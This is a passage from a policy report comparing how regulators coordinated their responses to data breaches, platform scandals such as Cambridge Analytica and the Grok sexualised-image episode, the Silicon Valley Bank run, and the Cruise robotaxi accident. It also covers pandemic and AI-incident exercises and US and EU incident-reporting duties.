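The Korean authorities responded much faster once they knew of the breach, most likely because Korea had a short reporting deadline and a ministry with clear responsibility for telecoms that could act without waiting for other agencies. American states also had reporting laws in 2017, but those mainly required companies to tell customers, and no federal agency had a comparable role for credit bureaus. The comparison is between different countries and industries, so it cannot show that responses have become faster everywhere. In 2025 the ministry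 and the privacy regulator still ran separate inquiries, and the older weakness that let SK Telecom keep its 2022 discovery to itself remained.

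## Case record: harms on online platforms

Harm on an online platform is often publicly known long before any authority acts. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The FTC already had an order covering Facebook's privacy practices, but it did not announce an investigation until March 2018.

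### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that ran on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook's rules also let apps collect data about their users' friends, and the company later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for American political campaigns.

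After the Guardian's article, Facebook removed the app and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data. It accepted their word and did not tell the people affected. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later told senators that the company had not informed the FTC either, because it considered the matter closed. The story became a scandal only on March 17, 2018, when the New York Times and the Observer published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

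Regulators had known about the underlying weakness for years. Canada's privacy commissioner criticised Facebook in 2009 for giving outside developers too much access to personal data, and Facebook promised changes. In 2011 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data-protection regulator that apps could take the data of users' friends. The FTC made a similar charge that year, and its 2012 order barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy. The order also required an outside assessor, whom Facebook paid, to check the company's privacy programme every two years. The assessor found that Facebook's controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, the period in which the Guardian's article appeared.

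Canada and the FTC responded to these early warnings by obtaining promises from Facebook, but neither checked well enough that Facebook had kept them. The 27 months after the article are better described as a period of inattention. The FTC had clear authority and a published allegation, but nothing on the public record shows that it pursued the matter in that time.

After March 2018 many authorities investigated at once. Thirty-seven state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Facebook within ten days.

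| Body | What it could examine | Result | Time from the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ICO | Handling of British users' data | £500,000 fine | 7 months |
| Attorney general of the District of Columbia | Misleading statements to consumers | Lawsuit, which a trial judge decided for the company in 2023 | 9 months to the filing |
| Privacy commissioners of Canada and British Columbia | Consent and safeguards under privacy law | Finding of violations, which Facebook disputed | 13 months |
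| Italy's data-protection authority | Handling of Italian users' data | €1 million fine | 15 months |
| FTC | Compliance with the 2012 order | $5 billion penalty and a stricter order | 16 months |
| SEC | Statements to investors | $100 million penalty | 16 months |
| Canada's Competition Bureau | Misleading privacy claims | C$9 million penalty | 26 months |
| Australia's privacy commissioner | Handling of Australian users' data | A$50 million payment scheme | 6 years and 9 months |

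Several of these bodies duplicated one another's work in establishing how the same quiz had collected the same kind of data. But because they had different powers, they also exposed different misconduct. The ICO found that Facebook had let developers collect data without clear enough consent and had done too little after 2015 to make sure they deleted it. The FTC found that Facebook had misled users about how much they could control what their friends' apps collected. The SEC found that, more than a year after learning that its users' data had been misused, Facebook had described such misuse to investors as only a possibility. A privacy regulator would have had little reason to read Facebook's filings to investors.

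The FTC's penalty was by far the largest because the 2012 order let it seek fines for a violation, which it could not do against Equifax. The $5 billion also covered other conduct, including using phone numbers that people had supplied for security to target advertising. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it left Facebook's business model intact.

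In March 2018, Facebook's inquiry into Cambridge Analytica also got in the way of an official one by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Auditors hired by Facebook were already inside Cambridge Analytica's London office when the ICO asked them to leave so that they would not compromise its own search for evidence. The ICO had been investigating political uses of personal data since May 2017, ten months before the scandal, but it still needed a warrant from a judge to enter the office, which it did not get until March 23.

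### Germany's competition case against Meta

Laws with different purposes can also apply to the same practice, and an agency enforcing one of them may have to interpret another. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, faced this problem when it investigated Facebook (now Meta).

In March 2016 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, began investigating Meta, then called Facebook. People in Germany could use Facebook only if they let the company combine their Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt ruled that this was an abuse of a dominant position and prohibited it unless users freely consented. The ruling relied largely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Meta objected that the GDPR leaves enforcement to data-protection authorities,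 and that the Irish authority takes the lead on Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland.

A German appeal court asked the EU Court of Justice whether competition authorities may interpret the GDPR, and the Court settled the question in case C-252/21 on July 4, 2023. If each authority could interpret the GDPR as it liked, a company might receive contradictory rulings on the same practice. But an authority that couldn't interpret it at all would have to ignore relevant evidence, since taking more personal data than the law allows may be one way a dominant company exploits its users.

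The court held that a competition authority may decide whether a company's terms violate the GDPR when it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. A violation may be a "vital clue" to such an abuse, but does not prove it. The authority's finding counts only for the competition case and does not replace the work of data-protection authorities. The court also required the agencies to cooperate:

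- The competition authority must check whether a data-protection authority or the court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
- If it is unsure what a ruling covers, or if a data-protection authority is examining similar conduct, it must consult that authority and consider waiting for its decision. It must also consult if nobody is investigating but it believes the company is violating the GDPR.
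- The data-protection authority must respond within a reasonable time. If it raises no objection or does not reply, the competition authority may continue.

The Bundeskartellamt had met this standard before the standard was set. In late 2018 it contacted two German data-protection authorities and the Irish one. All three confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and raised no objection.

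Consultation of this kind is less risky than requiring agencies to agree, because an agency that does nothing cannot block the others indefinitely. It is weaker in emergencies because the court did not define "reasonable time" in days or hours. The ruling also covers only competition authorities that rely on the GDPR, so it does not settle how a financial regulator and an AI regulator, for example, should divide a case.

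Overlap between regulators probably led to an earlier decision. Schrems's organisation filed complaints in May 2018 about Meta's legal basis for using personal data in advertising, a closely related question. The Irish authority announced fines of €390 million in those cases in January 2023, almost four years after the Bundeskartellamt's ruling. But litigation delayed the German ruling's effect. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case only in October 2024, after Meta gave users more control over combining their data and withdrew its appeal.

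### Sexualised images made with Grok

The authorities that dealt with Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, had much less time. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXSI, gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People began telling it to undress women and children in photographs. One analysis, cited in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026), found that more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

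Several laws already required X to consider such risks before launch. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to a special risk assessment that X had to send the Commission before adding features with a critical effect on the platform's risks. The GDPR requires an assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. British law requires an updated risk assessment before any significant change to a service. Authorities are still investigating whether X complied.

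These duties gave three regulators a reason to look at Grok, but all relied on X to do the assessment. According to Vergnolle, X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, did not mention Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Any regulator reading those reports could have noticed the omission, because Grok was plainly visible on the platform.

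| Authority | Law | First formal steps in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications law, including Section 233 | Notices on January 3 and 8, block on January 11 | Lifted the block on January 23 |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Ministerial rules for online services | Block on January 10 | Lifted the block conditionally on February 1 |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | Investigation on January 12 | Still open, with no provisional decision |
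| California's attorney general | State laws on intimate deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Investigation on January 14, cease-and-desist letter on January 16 | Gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation on January 26 | Still undecided in early December |
| UK ICO | Data-protection law | Investigation on February 3 | Covers both X and xAI |
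| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Inquiry notified to X on February 16 | Acts as lead authority for X across the EU |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer-protection law | Lawsuits on November 23 | Seek penalties and court orders |

Other authorities also put pressure on X. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) lists a French police raid on X's Paris offices, Indian demands for compliance reports and a five-day ultimatum from Brazil's chief prosecutor. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

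### Why some countries acted faster

Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its regulator's first notice. Media Selangor's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that misuse had continued despite two notices demanding effective safeguards. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator met X's representatives ten days after the block and lifted it two days later, once X had confirmed that the safeguards were in place. People can get round a national block with software that disguises their location, but X still had a reason to negotiate.

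Ofcom noticed the problem almost as early. It contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). But Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider X's reply before it can decide that X broke the law. Blocking a site requires a court order, and Ofcom said in a February update that the law sets a high bar for such orders and that a block could restrict freedom of expression (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia could block first and hear the company's assurances afterwards. The difference in speed came from the regulators' legal powers, since neither had to wait for another agency's consent.

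Britain also had a jurisdictional gap. The Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other on X, but it generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one person in private unless they are pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app and website. On the day Ofcom announced this, the ICO opened an inquiry into both X and xAI that covers how they developed and deployed Grok. The ICO's broader remit filled part of the gap, but its inquiry is about personal data, which fictional people in images don't have.

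Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which supervises X's European headquarters, was the slowest of the early investigators, though it said it had been in contact with X since the first media reports. California, xAI's home state, acted a month earlier, so the two cases give mixed support to the idea that an authority close to a company may be slow to act against it.

### Did so many regulators slow the remedy?

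Just Security calls these events "a textbook case of fragmented response". It argues that nobody effectively stopped the images, that nobody could have without international coordination, and that xAI did only the minimum each country required.

The order of events supports only part of this. On January 9 the company limited image tools on X to paying users. Rankin presents this as a response to national bans and investigations, but the first ban came a day later. Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) reports that late on January 14 the company announced restrictions on image editing for all users. This was 11 days after Malaysia's first notice, and it followed two national blocks, an Ofcom investigation and a California investigation opened earlier that day. At least some of the remedy therefore reached users everywhere without any agreement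 between governments.

The number of regulators probably made this change happen sooner. A company can ignore one small market or wait out one long investigation, but blocks in two countries made further blocks a realistic threat. If Ofcom had been the only regulator, its investigation would still have been open almost 11 months later. It is impossible to separate the effects of official pressure, bad publicity and the threat to X's place in the app stores, but there is no sign that any regulator held back because another was already acting.

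Just Security's claim that the company conceded little is better supported. Besides restricting editing, the company blocked the generation of some sexualised images of real people, but only in places where those images are illegal. Each national law mostly affected its own country, and Ofcom noted that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see.

The fix also left major gaps. Virginia alleges that people could still use Grok's separate app and website to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, and that X's January statements about its safeguards were misleading. A Reuters investigation found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented (cited in The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). SpaceXSI says that it acted promptly to tighten protections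 and that such images have no place on X or in Grok.

To prevent a repeat, Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of a cross-border harm. Faster exchange would have made little difference here, because the images were public and regulators on several continents already knew about them. It could matter much more for an event that only one company or country can see. Just Security also proposes a minimum response that every participating country must make, which addresses the main weakness in January, when users' protection depended on where they lived.

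The overlap also caused unusually few problems because the regulators wanted the same thing. X could satisfy many of them by restricting one feature, and the European Commission's order to preserve documents did not prevent it from doing so. An incident in which one authority wants a system shut down and another wants it kept running for study would be harder to coordinate.

### The investigations after January

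The duplication became easier to see once the company had changed the product. The Commission, the Irish authority and Ofcom are all examining how X prepared for Grok's risks, each under its own law. Ofcom ran its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. In October it dropped most of its case on children's access to pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator wanted to concentrate on illegal content and finish that work sooner.

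The EU meanwhile banned AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best answer while the Commission has yet to show that it can enforce the existing ones.

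| | Cambridge Analytica | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | About 18 months | Days |
| Reporting delay | Very short, as the first press report was public | Days, as the images were public |
| Action delay | 27 months until the ICO's search, 34 months until its fine on Facebook | About 2 weeks, until Indonesia's block |
| Explanation delay | About 4 years and 5 months, until an ICO report to Parliament | More than 11 months, with no official account yet |

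The reporting delay for Cambridge Analytica is correct only if some official read the Guardian in December 2015. If no official did, the delay could be as long as 17 months, ending when the ICO began its inquiry into political data. The action delay for Grok ends at the first block, when most of the world could still use the feature, so it is a poor measure of how long the harm lasted.

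## Fast responses by several agencies, and what rehearsals showed

Investigators write mostly about failures, so the crashes, breaches and platform scandals may make divided authority look worse than it is. In March 2023 several American financial agencies agreed within a weekend on how to contain a bank run. Later that year California's vehicle regulator took a company's driverless taxis off the road 22 days after an accident, even though the company had at first left the most important fact out of its account.

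### A bank run and a weekend decision

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served mainly technology companies and their investors. The FDIC insures deposits only up to $250,000, and most of the money in SVB's accounts was above that limit. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. Those sums together were about 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

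California's banking regulator closed SVB on March 10. On March 12, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which also depended heavily on uninsured deposits. Each regulator put the FDIC in charge of the bank it had closed.

Protecting the uninsured depositors took more steps. A 1991 law requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which normally rules out covering uninsured deposits if that would add to the fund's losses. The law makes an exception for threats to the wider economy. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) sets out who must agree:

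1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend the exception in writing.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the President.
3. The Secretary determines that the cheapest approach would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that using the exception would avoid or reduce the harm.

On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury, the Fed, and the FDIC announced that SVB's depositors would have access to all their money the next morning, and they made the same commitment to Signature's depositors (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC, 2023). The Fed and FDIC boards both voted unanimously, and the process took about two days. The Fed used a separate emergency power to offer other banks loans of up to a year, with $25 billion of Treasury money to cover possible losses.

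This speed counts against the prediction that action is slowest where several bodies must agree. That prediction was calculated as if each body decided independently, but these agencies prepared their decisions together. Their staffs shared figures all weekend, and the FDIC's lawyers sent drafts to the Treasury and two other regulators before the FDIC's board met. The law also already specified what had to be decided and who had to decide it, and everyone wanted to finish before banks opened on Monday.

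The agencies had good information too. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, collected real-time figures on withdrawals from many banks, so no single company could have hidden the problem by leaving it out of a report. The Treasury's balance-sheet data dated from the end of December, but it learned from the other agencies that customers were also withdrawing money from other banks.

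GAO thinks the guarantee probably helped. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the next week and levelled off the week after. But the emergency loans began at the same time, so GAO could not separate the effects of the two. The cost of insuring against default by similar banks also kept rising until the end of March.

A fast decision may also be unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* estimates that covering the uninsured deposits cost $16.7 billion, which the FDIC charged to 110 banks with large uninsured deposits. It warns that officials with broad emergency powers may intervene before they need to, and that other banks might have survived the withdrawals without help. Large depositors now have less reason to avoid risky banks.

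Officials had used the exception five times during the 2008–09 financial crisis, partly to justify programmes open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress restricted it to banks that the FDIC had already taken over. By 2023 the power had been used in one crisis and then corrected, which is not yet true of any emergency power over AI.

### Sixteen months of warnings

Supervisors had known about many of SVB's weaknesses long before it failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at its failure, about three times as many as similar banks had. In November 2021, 16 months before the run, examiners issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals. They left its rating in that area unchanged, partly because they had rated the bank satisfactory only four months earlier.

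Supervisors were just as slow to act on SVB's risk from rising interest rates. Examiners noted deficiencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2023) found that supervisors did not lower the bank's overall grade until August 2022.

Supervisors also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed SVB to fix its problems. The bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve's board then helped approve a guarantee for the bank's depositors within a weekend.

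The Federal Reserve describes its own supervision as "too deliberative" and says staff kept gathering evidence while they looked for consensus. Supervisors in San Francisco had the authority to change Silicon Valley Bank's ratings, but they usually sought agreement from the board's staff in Washington. Theorists expect such delays between agencies, but these arose within one, which supports the view that merging agencies can simply move a coordination problem inside the new agency.

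The FDIC was Signature's main federal supervisor. It rated the bank's ability to meet withdrawals less than satisfactory in 2017 but, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2023), kept the overall rating at satisfactory until 2023. In its own report, quoted in Fox Business' *Signature Bank collapse blamed on 'poor management,' FDIC report says*, the FDIC conceded that it could have been "more forward-looking and forceful".

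American banking law requires regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls. But examiners had given SVB's capital the highest available rating in August 2022, so this requirement was little use against a danger that came from interest rates and nervous depositors. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommends that Congress consider adding triggers for action based on other signs, such as interest-rate risk and poor management. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule of this kind for large bank holding companies in 2012 but never finished it.

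Federal Reserve officials told GAO that more specific criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new risks emerge. The objection is fair, since a trigger responds only to the measures its designers chose. But at SVB, examiners had discretion and issued a long list of findings without completing an enforcement action. It seems better to combine a few fixed triggers that force a decision with freedom for examiners to act sooner.

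### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

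Three regulators had power over Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated their use as taxis. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, could investigate defects in the cars.

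The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated how Cruise had dealt with these agencies, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. More than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Employees planned to play a 45-second video at those meetings and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, including those with NHTSA and the DMV, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

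| Authority | What it learned on October 3 | When it had the full video | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Saw an interrupted video, then received a copy | October 3 | Opened an investigation on October 16 |
| DMV | Saw a video that may have frozen | October 13 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 |
| CPUC | Took a phone call that left out the dragging | October 19 | Ordered Cruise on December 1 to show why it should not face sanctions |
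| City police, fire and transport agencies | Watched a clear video several times and asked about the dragging | Shown on October 3 | Had no power over the state permits |

City officials therefore understood the accident on the first day but had no power to suspend a permit. The DMV had that power but did not know about the dragging until another government agency eventually told it. This is a case of stranded information, but overlap also helped the information reach the DMV, because several agencies had spoken to Cruise separately and could compare what they had heard.

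Cruise's staff were no better coordinated. Different employees briefed different agencies, and two of the four who met the city agencies had never seen the full video. One told investigators that seeing the car move again was a "jolt of lightning". No senior manager brought the teams together afterwards to compare what officials had asked. When a regulator receives a company's account through several channels, the people giving it may know different things.

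Reporting deadlines did not fix this. NHTSA required Cruise to report a crash within a day of learning of it and to file an update on the tenth day. Cruise filed both, but according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, neither mentioned the dragging. The first report under these rules to mention it came on November 3, a month after the accident. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The delay in reporting the crash itself was only minutes because emergency services came to the scene, but the DMV waited much longer to learn of the dragging.

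The DMV could act alone. The rules listed in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) let it suspend permits immediately if the cars were unsafe or the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver inside. On the morning of the order, Cruise's chief executive called the DMV's director to try to prevent the suspension. Three days later, the company told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless service everywhere, so one state's decision soon had national effects.

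The action delay was 22 days, and the DMV had the full video for the last 11 of them. Cruise's omissions can therefore explain at most about half of the delay. The rest may reflect the time officials needed to establish what had happened and prepare an order that would survive a challenge.

It is harder to tell whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith also points out that its report covers almost none of Cruise's dealings with GM (Smith (2024)). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

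California acted again on November 11, 2026, against Waymo, another driverless-taxi company. Fortune reported that the state barred its cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so the state acted on a near miss. The highway patrol had seen some of what happened and did not have to wait for the company's video. The restriction was also narrower, since Waymo kept running on city streets. A regulator that can restrict part of a service gives up less by acting on an early warning than one that can only shut down the whole service or do nothing.

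### A pandemic rehearsal before the pandemic

Rehearsals avoid one bias in the case records because their organisers choose the event before anyone knows how the response will go. Crimson Contagion, which the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019, was among the largest. It ended with a four-day exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals and local health departments. In the scenario, travellers brought a new strain of influenza from China, and the first American case was in Chicago. Forecasters in the exercise expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

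The department's draft report, dated October 2019, found that the laws putting it in charge of a pandemic response were inadequate and sometimes conflicted. Participants were unsure what each federal agency should do, and the health department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had not clearly divided the work between them. States struggled to request supplies because they did not know the correct procedure. The country also could not make enough masks and other protective equipment for itself.

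Much of this happened again within months. Federal leadership of the coronavirus response changed twice in about seven weeks. The health secretary led the White House's task force from late January 2020, the vice president took over in late February, and FEMA began coordinating operations in mid-March. States competed with each other for masks and ventilators.

The exercise predicted the confusion over leadership and supplies well, but it was much less informative about detection because it opened with the imaginary virus already widespread. In February 2020, when finding cases mattered most, the government's first test kits, made by one agency, were faulty. Many other laboratories could not use their own tests without permission from a second agency, the Food and Drug Administration, which relaxed its policy only on February 29.

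Officials had about three months between the draft report and the first confirmed American case. That was too little time to rewrite conflicting laws, but enough to agree informally on who would direct operations. Although the rehearsal had revealed the problem, nobody with enough authority resolved it.

### Exercises for AI incidents

Agencies have practiced less for AI emergencies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their computer systems, held two tabletop exercises in 2024. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an imaginary event.

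More than 50 specialists from government and industry attended the first exercise, at a Microsoft office in Virginia in June. They worked through a security incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information about it. The second exercise took place in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models. It simulated an incident in financial services.

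CISA used both exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. Its checklists and contacts could prevent some of the confusion Cruise caused by briefing every agency separately. But CISA published no account of how long participants took or where they went wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether the plan would have worked under pressure.

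The choice of scenario also made it easier to settle who would lead. CISA is an obvious agency to call first when someone attacks a computer system, but less obviously so when a model takes a harmful action that nobody told it to take. CISA also has no general power to order an AI developer to shut a model down. To test who would lead in such a case, an exercise would have to include the agencies that might claim to lead and ask them to decide, within a fixed time, who could give the company an order.

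### Conditions that recur

Three conditions come up repeatedly in the fast responses. Officials had a power assigned in advance, one agency could take a useful first step alone, and the people deciding could get data directly. Malaysia's block on Grok is another of these fast responses.

| Response | Power assigned in advance | One agency could act alone | Direct access to data | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
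| Closing SVB | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 day from the run |
| Guaranteeing its deposits | Yes | No | Yes | 3 days from the run |
| Blocking Grok in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the images were public | 8 days from the first notice |
| Suspending Cruise | Yes | Yes | Not at first | 22 days from the accident |
| Correcting SVB's known weaknesses | Yes | Partly | Yes | No completed enforcement action in 16 months |

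The evidence is strongest for assigning power in advance. This had been done in every fast response and for the automatic trading halts, and confusion over who held power was a central finding of the Crimson Contagion exercise. The case for direct access to data rests mainly on Cruise, where officials lost up to 11 days without it. The ability to act alone looks less essential than theory suggests, since the deposit guarantee needed approval from two boards and a cabinet secretary and still took only a weekend.

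The last row shows that meeting the conditions does not guarantee a fast response. SVB's supervisors had legal powers and years of data, and they still waited. That changed in March 2023, when the harm became obvious and the agencies had a deadline. An unclear early sign from an AI developer would not make the harm obvious or set a deadline.

Five responses are too few to distinguish the effect of the three conditions from the effect of urgency, or of the experience American bank regulators had gained in 2008. Two of the cases were also chosen because they were fast, which is selection on the outcome in the other direction. A fairer test would list every emergency of a given kind over ten years, such as all bank runs or all serious robotaxi accidents, including those that ended quietly, and record the conditions before looking at the delays.

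## Counts of incident-reporting duties, from cyberattacks to frontier AI

Cruise reported its crash to the federal regulator on time but left out the most important fact. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that officials learn what they need, but when only one company can see an event, its report may be their only source. American companies that suffer cyberattacks have far more reporting duties than companies whose AI models carry out an attack.

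### The federal inventory

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required a count of federal duties to report cyber incidents, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) delivered in September 2023. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), 22 agencies had 45 rules in force, and proposed rules brought the total to 52.

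Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules required only that companies report "promptly" or "without delay". The rules also had different triggers, such as a "substantial loss" or a "serious impact", and agencies interpreted such terms differently. Agencies also disagreed about whether a possible attack that a company was still investigating counted as a reportable incident. Some telecoms companies had to file two reports on the same incident with a single agency, the Federal Communications Commission, so merging agencies would not have removed every duplicate.

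DHS made eight recommendations. Under these, agencies would share one definition of a reportable incident, one form and a normal deadline of 72 hours, with less time for attacks on critical national functions and more for those that only exposed personal data. Agencies would also accept later updates, pass reports to each other and coordinate their contacts with a company during a crisis. The proposed definition included attacks that "could reasonably lead to" serious harm, so it would have covered many near misses.

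The leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed to the federal report on harmonizing cyber incident reporting (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*, 2023). The report reached Congress eight months late, and officials blamed unexpectedly long reviews between agencies (GAO, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2024). By May 2026, DHS had still not reported on its progress with the recommendations (GAO, *Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2026). A voluntary forum where regulators had discussed aligning their rules had been inactive since late 2024.

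In its own count, GAO found 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements, and 48 of them, from 27 agencies, require companies to report incidents. The rise from 45 to 48 means little, because GAO used its own search method and acknowledges that others might classify some rules differently.

Neither total shows how many reports one company owes, because many of the rules apply to a single sector. Of the 48 rules, 15 apply to financial services, 11 to transport and one to nuclear plants. A better measure is how many rules apply to one company after one attack. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that financial companies told GAO one incident could require a report to the credit-union regulator within 72 hours and a disclosure under SEC rules within four business days. CIRCIA would add a third report, and the three requirements each define an incident differently.

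### What duplicate reports cost

Most evidence on how much time companies lose to duplicate reports comes from the companies themselves. GAO has held three panels with industry representatives since 2025. It reports that several participants in the first two said complying with overlapping rules left them less time to respond to attacks or strengthen their defences.

Public money paid for the panels, but the speakers represented industries that would benefit from lighter rules. GAO chose the third panel's six members from organisations that had already commented on federal proposals, and the two from the energy sector came from trade associations. Duplicate reports could plausibly distract people who are trying to contain an attack, but the panels collected opinions and did not measure hours, so they cannot show how much.

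A duty can also produce very few reports. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with energy companies, describes an American electricity standard under which companies filed only 16 reports in four years. None of those incidents reached the standard's threshold for a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident". Under a rule like that, companies may spend more time deciding whether incidents must be reported than writing reports. One useful precedent is that companies can submit the standard's reports on a form they already use for the Department of Energy.

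### Two attempts at a single channel

Before CIRCIA, no single federal law covered incident reporting across all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. The law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, from when they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But companies have no duty under it until CISA issues a final rule defining which companies and incidents the law covers.

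CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. It then planned to finish in May 2026, but cancelled public meetings that spring because its funding had lapsed, and moved the date to September. The rule went to the White House on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

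CIRCIA may not reduce duplication much when it takes effect. Existing sector rules will remain, so many companies will have one more report to file unless CISA accepts a report they already send elsewhere. CISA has said it will explore this option for financial companies. CISA's proposed rule is also narrower than the definition DHS recommended. It covers incidents that lead to substantial harm, as well as break-ins through a cloud provider or another supplier, but not attacks that merely could have caused harm.

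In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* explains that companies would file reports on one platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass them to the relevant national authorities. The platform would accept reports under laws on cybersecurity, personal data, financial companies' computer systems and critical services, but not reports of AI incidents. Telefónica, a telecoms company, would be one of the platform's users.

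The plan for a single portal was still under discussion in March 2026, when France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint paper on it, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). The portal would save companies from describing the same attack on several forms, but several authorities could still receive the report and each open an inquiry.

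### The duties for frontier AI

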